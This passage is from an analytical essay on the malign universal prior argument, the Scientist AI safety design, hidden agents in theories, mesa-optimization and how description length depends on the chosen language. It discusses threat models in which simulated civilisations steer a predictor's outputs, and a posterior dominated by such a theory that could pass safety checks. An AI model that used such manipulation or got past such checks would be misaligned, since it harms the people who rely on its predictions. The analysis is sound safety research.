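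Cohen eventually accepted that the inhabitants are not completely ignorant. The output is probably simple relative to their world, so if they write a particular string somewhere in that world, that string becomes slightly more likely to appear in the output. Cohen still expected their control to be very limited and imprecise. The objection thus became an estimate of $\ell_{\text{chan}}$ rather than an impossibility proof.

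Xu also considers the problem that the simplest channels start at the beginning of a universe, long before anyone is there to control them. The theory with an agent must therefore specify a later starting time. The plain theory must do the same, because there were no cameras on Earth for the universe's first 13.8 billion years. A late time need not take many more bits to specify than an early one.

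### Limits on computation

To pick targets and copy their data, the inhabitants would have to simulate other universes, or at least understand them very well. That takes computing power they could use for something else. Xu replies that the amount needed is roughly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. The task becomes much harder if a user's data depend on the exact details of that user's history.

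*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) extends the objection by arguing that the malign prior argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. If understanding the prior takes as much power as using it, the inhabitants can't gain an advantage over the users. A commenter replied that such gaps are very common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

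This reply seems right for approximations of the prior that run on real computers. The exact universal prior is different because no algorithm can compute it. Even so, the inhabitants don't have to calculate all its predictions, only to know the data that a user will feed into it and roughly how a false prediction would affect the user's decision. Getting this information becomes harder once the user has acted on earlier predictions, because later data then depend partly on the prior itself.

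Users have limited computing power too, and nobody can run an entire universe to find out what it predicts, so Xu allows that the problem might be irrelevant in practice. Kosoy disagrees in a review, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out in general terms which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations tend to want, without simulating any of them in detail. If the AI also favoured simple explanations of its own observations, it might conclude that it was probably in someone's simulation and predict accordingly.

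### Would they bother?

Xu doubts that civilisations trying to influence the same decision in opposite directions would often cancel each other out. Weight halves with every extra bit, so a single simple universe might have most of the influence for any given version of the prior. Even a hundred equally influential civilisations could avoid a wasteful contest if each acted with a probability of 1%. But if everyone who thought about the universal prior decided that it was too dangerous to use, there would be no decisions for civilisations to influence.

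Cohen also objected that inhabitants who believe they exist only because someone is running their universe to make predictions would risk their own existence by making a false one. In Christiano's account, the same civilisation appears in many programs that read it in different ways, so it doesn't see itself as depending on just one of them. It cares about what happens in the universes it can influence, and it would give up very little by making an attempt. If a civilisation decides at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of doing so, the penalty to the rival theory is only about 7 bits.

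Yet Christiano's main uncertainty about the whole argument was whether any advanced civilisation would be motivated to do such a thing. Calculation also helps least with this question. If one civilisation in a billion tried, $\log_2(1/w)$ would be 30 bits, which would be more than offset if the rival saved hundreds of bits on locating our data. If none ever tried, the rival would have no weight, however short its laws were.

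### LawZero's answer

In Appendix C.3 of their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue as a fallback against hidden-agent theories that the posterior can model malicious agents without being one. They reason that conditioning a prior on a fixed set of data doesn't give the posterior goals about its own answers. When the system considers the effects of releasing an answer, it treats the release as an outside intervention, which can change its beliefs about the future but not about the past.

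The malign prior argument, however, doesn't depend on the predictor having goals. If a predictor averages its theories by weight, its predictions will reflect those of any heavily weighted theory.

The system also cannot count on such a theory to predict the harm its agent intends, because Christiano's civilisation chooses the predictions, including predictions of harm. Suppose the plain theory gives a 5% probability that an action will cause a disaster, the rival gives 0%, and the rival is six bits shorter. The plain theory then has 1/65 of the weight, and the weighted average falls to less than 0.08%, which makes the system less cautious about an action that may be dangerous.

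The remaining safeguard is to ask the system to explain its data. Asking for the probability of a sentence such as "someone outside our universe chose these data" can fail, because in Scientist AI every such sentence is a variable whose value each theory computes. A theory that takes all its values from the civilisation's channel will take this one from there too, so the civilisation can make it "false".

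Inspecting the theories themselves would work better. In the 2026 design each causal theory is also a variable, so the system could in principle report which theories have the most weight. The rival's text might describe a universe with physics unlike ours and a strange rule for reading data out of that universe, which a careful reader would notice even though the text would not mention an agent. If the rival's universe had the same laws as ours, only the reading rule would look suspicious. But the component that produces explanations proposes a small set of statements relevant to a question, and Bengio and colleagues don't specify how people would get whole theories out of the system.

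The paper also requires every mechanism that governs the future to be identical to one that already operated in the past. This excludes theories whose laws change on a set date, but it doesn't exclude the rival, because "run this universe and read that channel" is the same rule before and after the civilisation starts to lie.

Besides the safety theorem, Bengio and colleagues require that the posterior's own guarded answers add no more than an acceptable amount of risk. They say this condition "must be checked or assumed". Like the theorem, the check uses the posterior's probabilities, so a posterior dominated by the rival could pass it.

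Scientist AI's theories are about whether sentences are true, rather than about the feed from one device, and they can use natural language. This may offer more protection than Appendix C.3, although Bengio and colleagues don't present it as a reply to Christiano. A theory that can refer to "rain in Montreal" doesn't have to specify which of $10^{24}$ planets Montreal is on. That could remove much of $\ell_{\text{loc}}$, the description length that lets the rival compete, while the rival would still have to specify its channel and its targets. But if the theory also has to derive the weather from physics, it must specify which part of the physical world "Montreal" refers to, which brings back most of $\ell_{\text{loc}}$.

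## The argument that goals can shorten a description

For a lot of ordinary data, a theory is shorter if it includes an agent's goals. A theory of a kitchen needs a separate entry for nearly every movement of the cook's hands unless it includes what the cook wants, which makes most of those entries unnecessary. This conflicts with the premise in section 3.7.6 that deleting an agent leaves a shorter theory that works just as well. Bengio and colleagues can accept that goals shorten some theories, since the title of their section refers only to "hidden agendas" and a cook's agenda isn't hidden. But if goals often shorten theories, preferring short theories doesn't automatically mean preferring theories without agents.

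### The intentional stance

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

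"She wants the cup" predicts many movements at once. Her hand will end up on the cup whether the cup is to her left or her right, and even if someone moves it while she is reaching. A description of her muscle movements would need a separate entry for each case. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the telephone learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew all of physics but nothing about wants could make the same prediction, but only by tracking a vast number of particles, including those that make the car brake at a junction five miles away.

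According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If it consists mostly of alternating blocks of ten, stating the pattern and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. As the exceptions multiply, the saving shrinks and eventually disappears.

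Predictions based on goals have exceptions too. Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety percent of the legal moves. That shortens a record of the game by $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, per move. If describing the player's aim and a method for rating moves took 10,000 bits, the total reduction would equal that added length after about 3,000 moves, or 75 games of 40 moves each.

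Some of the shortcuts that Dennett describes make prediction easier without shortening the theory. He imagines an enormous pattern in the Game of Life that plays chess against itself. Predicting it by asking which move is best for White is far easier than calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. But the rules and the list of starting cells are already a complete theory of the pattern. Adding that it plays chess would only make the theory longer, and the universal prior does not favour theories that make calculation easier. Goals shorten a theory when it would otherwise have to list the details of the behaviour one by one. Anyone predicting human behaviour is in this position, because nobody has a complete description of people's initial physical state.

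### A walker in a grid

Suppose a walker moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 32 by 32 squares that contains ten straight walls. It always takes a shortest route around the walls to one particular square, wherever it starts.

One theory lists the walker's move from each square. There are four possible moves, so each entry takes 2 bits. The other theory consists of a map, a goal and a rule for finding paths.

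| Part of the goal theory | Contents | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Map | ten walls, each with a starting square (10 bits), a direction (1) and a length (5) | 160 |
| Goal | one of 1,024 squares | 10 |
| Path-finding rule | a search for the shortest route, with a fixed way of breaking ties | 300 |
| Whole theory | | 470 |

The 300 bits are an assumption, and the other figures follow from the size of the grid. After the walker has crossed 235 different squares, the list is 470 bits long, the same as the goal theory, and with any further new square the goal theory is shorter. A dozen walks that each cross twenty new squares are enough to pass that point. A list for all of the roughly 900 open squares would take about 1,800 bits, almost four times as many as the goal theory. Unlike the list, the goal theory also predicts what the walker will do on squares it has never visited.

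The break-even point depends on how the walker behaves. If it makes a wrong move one time in ten, recording the errors takes about 0.63 bits per move. The goal theory then saves only 1.37 bits per new square and becomes shorter than the list at the 343rd square. If the walker switches to a new destination, the goal theory needs only 10 more bits, while the list must record each move of the new route.

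If the walker instead starts from the same square every day and repeats the same 30 moves, the list takes 60 bits and never grows. The goal theory then stays 410 bits longer, even if the walker does want to reach the target square.

On a grid with no walls, the rule "go sideways to column 20, then up or down to row 7" reaches the goal from anywhere without any search, and it is much shorter than 470 bits. Always arriving at the same place therefore makes an agent the shortest explanation only if the walls are also complicated enough that a search takes fewer bits to describe than a set of fixed reactions.

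### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this kind of comparison into a Bayesian calculation. Describing a system as a device means specifying directly how its outputs depend on its inputs, while describing it as an agent means specifying what it is trying to achieve. An agent description fits a falling stone poorly, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is still a much shorter description than a list of the network's weights.

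The calculation starts with two mixtures, one of devices and one of agents, and gives each a prior probability of one half. If $M_d(D)$ and $M_g(D)$ are the probabilities that the two mixtures give to the observed behaviour $D$, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid D)=\frac{M_g(D)}{M_g(D)+M_d(D)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move according to its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 24 possible situations and four moves, there are $4^{24}$ such devices, so specifying one takes 48 bits. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons, and the goals have equal weight, so specifying the goal takes 2 bits. Both devices and agents can make mistakes at an unknown rate.

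Each result below, converted to bits, is the length of the code that a mixture provides for the triangle's moves. The description with the shorter code is more probable.

| Behaviour | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
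| Changing its goal partway | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The triangle that went straight to a balloon was about 900 times more likely to be an agent than a simple device. The triangle that took almost twice as many steps as necessary was also more probably an agent, because its balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would have been unlikely to get there. A rule for turning at walls describes the wall-following triangle in less than half as many bits as a goal of avoiding walls does. For the random walk, both codes are slightly longer than the 200 bits needed to list its 100 moves outright, as in Dennett's noisiest pictures.

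For the changing goal, the code took 44 bits when the mixture contained agents that could switch goals, but 133 bits when its agents had to keep one goal throughout. In the second case, the device was the better description.

The prior of one half favours agents because it leaves out the bits needed to describe the map and the planning procedure. In the grid-walker example, those parts account for 460 of the 470 bits. Adding even 20 bits for the planner to the agent mixture's description length would have reversed the classification of the triangle that went straight to a balloon. Orseau and colleagues discuss a related problem for priors that penalise computing time. If the prior penalises devices for their computation but doesn't penalise agents for planning, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest handicapping agents in some other way, for example by doubling the penalty on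 the length of a goal.

They also consider using Solomonoff's prior for devices. The devices would then include every program, and some programs plan. The length of a planning program includes the planning procedure once. Describing an agent as a device would take at most a fixed number of extra bits, enough for an interpreter that turns goals into actions. So the intentional stance can save arbitrarily many bits compared with a list of moves, but only a limited number compared with the shortest program of any kind.

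These experiments used short paths and four possible goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they were limited to small gridworlds and tests a related method in more complex environments.

### Search as a compressed policy

If goals and search can shorten a description of behaviour, a process that looks for short programs may find one that itself searches. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make this argument about trained algorithms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, so it concerns goals in the predictor itself, not hidden agents in the predictor's theories. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer.

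Their example is a program that has to find its way through one long, complicated maze. A program that lists every turn is long, whereas a general method for solving mazes is fairly short, because the program receives the maze as an input and doesn't have to contain a map. If training selects for short programs, it might produce one that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one. With the figures from the grid-walker example, a 300-bit search is shorter than a list of moves when the route is longer than 150 steps.

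Hubinger and colleagues expect search to shorten a description most when situations differ in their details but share a general structure, as positions in chess or Go do. Search doesn't shorten the description of perfect play at noughts and crosses, where simple rules are enough, or of a classifier trained on random noise, which has no structure to exploit.

They illustrate the effect of variety with a toy model. Training has a total of $P$ bits of optimization power, which measures how far it can narrow down the possible programs. It spends $f(x)$ of them on giving the program the ability to do $x$ bits of optimization for itself, and spreads the rest over $N$ situations that each need a different policy. The amount available in each situation is

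$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

If each bit of search ability takes $c$ bits of training to produce, so that $f(x)=cx$, this expression grows with $x$ whenever $N>c$. Search is then worthwhile once there are more than $c$ different situations, just as path-finding became worthwhile once the walker had crossed enough different squares.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, because it favours working out useful rules in advance over searching each time. They also speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. All these claims concern what a preference for short programs would favour, and training real networks may not amount to such a preference.

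### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

Even when a goal shortens a description, the description's length may not identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a result about this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a pair: a reward function $R$, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner $p$, which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. A pair fits a person if $p(R)=\pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's behaviour in every situation.

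Many absurd pairs also fit. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of them:

- a reward function that is zero everywhere, with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for doing exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the same pair with both parts reversed, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward and the reward function punishes $\pi$.

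The second pair resembles the objective that Hubinger and colleagues jokingly assign to a bottle cap, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

In any reasonable programming language, these degenerate pairs are within a small constant of the shortest possible length. Any pair that fits the person produces $\pi$ when the planner is applied to the reward, so $\pi$ can't take many more bits than the shortest pair, and each degenerate pair is just $\pi$ with a few extra instructions. Reversing the pair that people would consider correct also adds very little length. A walker that skilfully seeks a square behaves exactly like one that hates the square and always makes the worst possible choice, and the second description needs only two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that including running time in the measure of complexity doesn't remove the problem.

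In their more realistic poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want Bob's money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, in order to flatter him, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds better cards.

"Within a small constant" can still mean a large difference in probability. If the extra instructions take ten bits, each degenerate pair has 1/1,024 of the weight of the pair it was built from. Simplicity would then favour the intended pair, if that pair is the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is not true of human beings, because a correct account of a person has to include exactly how strong each bias is. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for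 wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and centuries of work have produced no simple method for inferring goals from behaviour. This part of their case is an informal conjecture.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, replied that these considerations show only that the intended pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the shortest way to produce the behaviour, which may be complex too. Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much, because it applies equally well to physics. The history of the universe fits either a law that lists everything that happens and needs no starting conditions, or starting conditions that list everything and a law that does nothing. If the true laws are the shortest way to produce the history, these rivals contain them and are slightly longer, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

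Armstrong answered that the intended pair contains extra information because it separates biases from preferences. For example, paying more for tastier chocolate reflects a preference, while paying more after seeing an irrelevant number reflects a bias. Armstrong compared the pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures. Such a file must be longer than a file for the first picture alone, unless the second picture can easily be derived from the first. Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong was assuming there is no short way to derive the biases from the behaviour, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong agreed that a short way might exist but took the failure to find one as evidence that it doesn't.

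Another commenter said that simplicity may be enough to predict what people will do, but not to split their behaviour into a planner and a reward, because people probably don't contain a reward function that drives everything they do. A different commenter suggested that people's statements about what they want could rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong replied that these statements are also behaviour, and that treating them as evidence about preferences requires an assumption that doesn't come from observation.

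Kokotajlo did not believe simplicity was sufficient. One reason came from the malign prior argument, in which inhabitants of a simple universe might write out a person's behaviour in giant letters. The shortest way to produce that behaviour might then be to run their universe and read the letters.

A predictor does not need to settle this dispute, because all the pairs give the same behaviour in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them to general relativity and a rival theory that is less likely beforehand but makes identical predictions. The choice between pairs matters to someone who wants to help Alice, because they need to know whether she would rather win or lose.

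When data are limited, different goals can fit everything observed so far but lead to different behaviour later. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well, and neither is clearly shorter, but they lead to different places once the doors are blue. A theory may therefore correctly include an agent but give it the wrong goal.

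### When an agent pays for itself

Adding an agent to a theory shortens the total description when the agent's goal accounts for regularities that would otherwise take extra bits to describe. If the agent takes $k$ bits to describe and saves $s$ bits per observation, the description is shorter once there are more than $k/s$ observations. The saving $s$ is large when behaviour changes with the circumstances but keeps leading to the same result, as when a person's hand reaches a cup wherever the cup is placed. Most data about people contain such regularities, so a good theory of those data will include agents.

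None of this supports adding a hidden agent if a plain theory already explains the data. Then $s$ is zero, and no number of observations will make up for $k$. Dennett makes a similar point about the lectern in a lecture hall. We could correctly predict that it won't move by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew it wouldn't move, and we chose the belief and the desire to match.

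*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test of whether a system is consistent with being an agent, in place of Dennett's comparison of predictions. A system passes if its physical states can be read as beliefs and its behaviour is the best possible for some goal, given those beliefs. Passing shows that the system can be described as an agent, but not that describing it this way saves any bits.

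Christiano's simple universes don't get their advantage from goals either, since the data they predict can be as free of purpose as the weather.

Suppose the neighbour with the rain gauge takes 50 bits to describe. While the gauge reads correctly, the odds against the theory that includes the neighbour stay at $2^{50}$ to 1. Suppose the neighbour then starts to lower the readings whenever the hedge is dry. Under the plain theory, the false readings are unexplained errors, but a theory with a neighbour who wants a green hedge can predict them. If those predictions save half a bit a day, the two theories are equally probable after 100 days of tampering.

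## The argument that description length depends on the chosen language

The neighbour who tampers with the rain gauge took 50 bits to describe in one language, but might take 5,000 in another. The argument in section 3.7.6 relies on one theory being longer than another, and a theory has a length only relative to a chosen reference language. Defenders of description length usually reply with a theorem that limits how much the choice of language can change a theory's length.

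### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal languages. Because V is universal, it is possible to write an interpreter in V, which is a program that reads any U program and carries it out. Placing the interpreter in front of a U program makes a V program. So a description in V never needs to be longer than the one in U plus the interpreter, and the same holds in the other direction. If $L_U(x)$ is the description length of $x$ in U, and $c$ is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, then

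$$|L_U(x)-L_V(x)|\le c \quad\text{for every } x.$$

This is the invariance theorem. The constant $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$.

Interpreters can be very short. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a minimal programming language with a 232-bit interpreter for itself. In a byte-based version of the language, an interpreter for Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, takes 829 bits. Tromp leaves the reverse, an interpreter for his language written in Brainfuck, as an exercise.

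A file of 829 bits holds only about a hundred typed characters, but in a prior, 829 bits is a factor of $2^{829}$, or more than $10^{249}$. The ten bits in section 3.7.6 are a factor of 1,024. There is even more room for disagreement when comparing two theories, because switching languages could lengthen the first theory by the length of one interpreter and shorten the second by the length of the other. A hidden-agent theory that is ten bits longer than the plain theory in U could therefore be hundreds of bits shorter in V without violating the theorem.

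The theorem gives only an upper limit. Two languages may give similar description lengths for most theories anyone cares about, but the theorem cannot guarantee this for any particular pair. Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If we fix two languages and then let the data grow, the two description lengths per symbol converge, but if we fix the data first and then choose the languages, the difference "can be literally anything". Section 3.7.6 is in the second situation, because it compares two given theories before a language is chosen.

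### The same two theories in two languages

Suppose the rain gauge reads low on some days, depending on six true-or-false conditions, such as whether the hedge is dry and whether anyone is at home. The plain theory is a table listing "low" or "correct" for each of the 64 combinations. The hidden-agent theory is that a neighbour who wants a green hedge lowers the reading whenever that would help. If the neighbour's best choice matches the table in all 64 cases, the two theories make identical predictions.

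Language A has no word for an agent, so the theory must spell out a planning procedure, which we assume takes 300 bits, as with the grid walker. Language B is the same except that each mechanism begins with one extra bit. A 0 means that an ordinary mechanism follows, while a 1 means that an agent makes the choice and only its goal needs to be specified.

| Part of the description | Plain, in A | Hidden agent, in A | Plain, in B | Hidden agent, in B |
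|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Six conditions, 10 bits each | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Table of 64 entries | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Planning procedure | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total bits | 124 | 370 | 125 | 71 |

In language A, the plain theory is 246 bits shorter, so the prior odds are about $10^{74}$ to 1 in its favour. In language B, the hidden-agent theory is 54 bits shorter, so the prior odds are about $10^{16}$ to 1 in its favour. Switching from A to B changes the difference in length by 300 bits, which is the length of the planning procedure built into B.

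In this example the neighbour replaces the table. Section 3.7.6 is about an agent added to a theory that already works, and there a word for "agent" isn't enough to reverse the ranking. In language B, a theory that keeps the table and adds a neighbour who never touches the gauge is still at least 11 bits longer than the theory with the table alone. Reversing this ranking takes a stranger language, such as one in which somebody watches over every mechanism unless the theory includes 20 extra bits to rule this out. The plain theory would then be longer than the theory with the idle neighbour. Such a language can still be universal, and the invariance theorem applies to it too.

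### The Wrong Razor

*The Wrong Razor* (2026), a conference paper by the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett, contains a general result of this kind. For any prior that gives every hypothesis in a finite set a probability above zero, some prefix-free code has a simplicity prior, $2^{-L}$, within a factor of two of that prior.

The result follows from the correspondence between codes and probabilities. Starting from a prior $P$, we give each hypothesis $h$ a codeword of length

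$$L(h)=\lceil -\log_2 P(h)\rceil,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \tfrac12 P(h)<2^{-L(h)}\le P(h).$$

The weights $2^{-L(h)}$ add up to at most 1, so a prefix-free code with these lengths exists. Rounding each length up to a whole number adds less than one bit, which gives the factor of two.

For example, a suspicious gardener might think there is a 90% chance that the neighbour is tampering with the gauge, a 6% chance that it leaks and a 4% chance that frost has damaged it. The formula gives codewords of 1, 5 and 5 bits, such as 0, 10000 and 10001. With this code, the neighbour is by far the simplest explanation, so the gardener can claim to be following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories.

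So a rule to prefer short descriptions excludes almost nothing if it doesn't specify the language. The argument about hidden agents needs a separate reason to use a language in which describing such agents takes many bits.

The theorem doesn't show that all codes are equally sensible, or that any language in actual use gives shorter descriptions to theories with hidden agents. The gardener's code was built to match a prior the gardener already held. Someone who chooses a code before considering the theories can't tailor it in this way, and once the code is fixed, extra bits lower a theory's prior.

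The restriction to finite sets does not matter much, because we can build the gardener's code into a universal language by putting a 0 in front of its three codewords and a 1 in front of every program in an ordinary language. The new language still ranks the neighbour first, as long as the ordinary programs for the three theories are longer than the gardener's codewords.

Bennett (2023) had already argued against choosing the shortest hypothesis, and proposed choosing the "weakest" correct one, which is roughly the one that leaves the most further possibilities open. In *The Wrong Razor*, Bennett proves that this choice is optimal if the requirements not yet seen are exchangeable, meaning that their probabilities don't depend on how they are ordered or labelled. This avoids choosing a code but relies on an assumption about the unseen requirements.

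### Bad languages for systems that act

The choice of language can matter even more for a system that acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. If a system uses the universal prior only to predict a computable sequence, changing the language changes the bound on its number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's performance has no comparable guarantee.

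They start with any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They then define a world $\nu$ that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, $\nu$ gives zero reward forever. The new prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. This is also a universal prior. Under it, AIXI follows the policy as long as doing so has an expected reward above $\varepsilon$ (on a scale from 0 to 1). While it obeys, its observations can't distinguish $\nu$ from $\xi$, so the threat keeps its weight. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. If AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior could make it keep to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing.

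Translating between the bad language and the ordinary one takes very few bits. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, interpreting the ordinary language in the bad one takes at most ten bits. The interpreter in the other direction must contain the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is short. So requiring languages to have short interpreters for each other would not reliably exclude dogmatic priors.

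Meulemans and colleagues note that adding exploration can help, because the agent then sometimes tries actions it would otherwise avoid. Leike and Hutter warn that one such method requires the agent to take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

Scientist AI is meant to predict, not to seek rewards, so it would not avoid an action to escape a predicted punishment. Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI's predictions about the course it follows become accurate over time, but its predictions about actions it never takes can stay wrong. People would want to ask Scientist AI about untried actions, for example whether a new experiment is dangerous, and a bad choice of language could affect those answers for a long time.

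### Short English phrases for complex minds

The 2026 version of Scientist AI allows theories to mix natural language, mathematics and computer code. Each part of a theory can use whichever form is shortest, with a few extra bits to indicate which form comes next. If English has a short phrase for a hidden agent, the mixed language has one too, however long the equivalent code would be. For example, "Someone arranged it" is three words, or 48 bits if each word comes from a vocabulary of 65,536.

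The standard answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor*. Explaining lightning by saying that Thor is angry takes only a few words because the listener already knows what anger is. On this view, the length of the explanation should include a description of Thor's mind, and a computer program that simulates an angry mind would be far longer than one that simulates Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism.

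This answer is right if computer code is the proper measure of length, but it assumes that it is, since the missing length is measured in another language. If the reference language already contains minds, the bits that describe them are part of the language and don't lower any theory's prior. A commenter on the essay defends English on these grounds, arguing that the Norse already knew about human beings, so any theory they had of the world had to include angry agents, and that their language contained useful assumptions about their surroundings. The commenter still thinks the thunder-god theory is bad, but not because of its length.

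The online discussion *Is the human brain a valid choice for the universal Turing machine* uses as its reference machine a person in an empty room with an endless notebook, who reads instructions in English and writes down the observations they imply. On this machine, blaming everything on a witch at the end of the street is one of the shortest hypotheses. The machine is a legitimate choice if the person lives long enough and follows instructions reliably, because the instructions can include any Python program.

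The best reply in the discussion is that the witch hypothesis still has to produce the data. If the data are a video of someone walking through a building, the theory must specify what the witch did to cause exactly that video, which takes many more bits. *Occam's Razor* makes a similar point about coin tosses. A program that stores the result HTTHHT fits it 64 times better than a fair coin does, but storing it takes six bits, which cancels the advantage. Similarly, "someone arranged it" predicts very little until the theory specifies what they arranged.

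This reply doesn't rule out a hidden agent that hasn't yet affected the data. A theory could add "someone is waiting to interfere" to the plain theory and predict the data equally well. Those five words take 80 bits, while describing the same agent in code might take thousands. Adding the agent lowers the prior in either language, as section 3.7.6 requires, but by very different amounts. The English version is also vague, and a theory that predicts when and how someone will interfere needs more words.

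In Scientist AI, the inference network would have to turn such sentences into probabilities, so it would play much the same role as the person in the room. A commenter worries that a brain is more like a posterior than a prior, because it already contains what the person has learned. The same concern applies to a network trained on human writing, because it would already have many expectations about what "someone" is likely to do, and the length of the theory wouldn't include them.

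Philosophers distinguish syntactic simplicity, the length and elegance of a theory's principles, from ontological simplicity, the number of kinds of things it assumes to exist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simplicity*). *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* argues that ontological simplicity is what we really care about, and suggests using a language that makes a theory's ontology easy to specify. Such a language might treat "someone" as an extra entity whose beliefs and goals need describing. But a commenter points out that any ontology rich enough to support universal computation can serve as the basis of a universal machine. We would then have to choose between ontologies instead of programming languages.

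### Is any language natural?

One defence is to agree on a language in advance. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a shared machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can settle on because it stands out. The other machines that matter should have short interpreters on this machine. People could still use their favourite languages, but the interpreters would count as part of the background information they bring to a problem. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* adds that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a way of encoding programs, and that a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine.

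A language close to the mathematics of physics is an obvious candidate for measuring description length. It has no minds built in, and theories that are short in it have predicted the world extremely well. But we learned of this success from data, so it can't justify choosing the language independently of all evidence.

Attempts to define a natural choice of language without appealing to experience have not worked. Leike and Hutter describe one by Markus Müller, who weighted machines by how easily they simulate one another and looked for weights that remain stable, but no such weights exist. In the discussion about brains, a commenter suggested starting with any machine, finding the machine with the shortest description on it, and repeating. The commenter then withdrew the idea because someone could build a machine that gives itself the shortest description.

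A language based on physics, with no word for "agent", also does little about Christiano's worry. The neighbour takes a long description in such a language, but a simple universe takes a short one, and any civilisation inside it, such as Christiano's, adds nothing to the length.

A different defence is to accept only conclusions that don't depend on the language. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the predictions of a theory based on a universal prior are those that hold for every choice of universal machine. By this standard, the claim that a hidden agent adds ten bits to a theory, making it 1,024 times less probable, is not a prediction, because the number of extra bits changes with the machine.

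### More data and learned languages

The length of an interpreter doesn't grow with the data, so if two theories make different predictions, enough evidence can outweigh a bad choice of language. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Computable approximations of these priors may not converge even when a computable process generates the data.

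A system could learn a language instead of having one fixed in advance. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes an ideal predictor that spreads its initial weight over all universal machines and then favours those that predict a dataset well. The usual limit on a mixture's log loss applies, with machines in place of theories. If the machine that represents the data's true source starts with a weight of one in a million, the excess loss is less than 20 bits in total, or less than 0.02 bits per document over 1,000 documents.

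After learning from the dataset, this predictor is equivalent to one that uses a single new universal machine, so learning has in effect replaced its language. But the limit still depends on the starting weights, so the initial choice of a language has become a choice of how to weight the languages. Young also proves that these predictors make up exactly the same class as ordinary universal priors.

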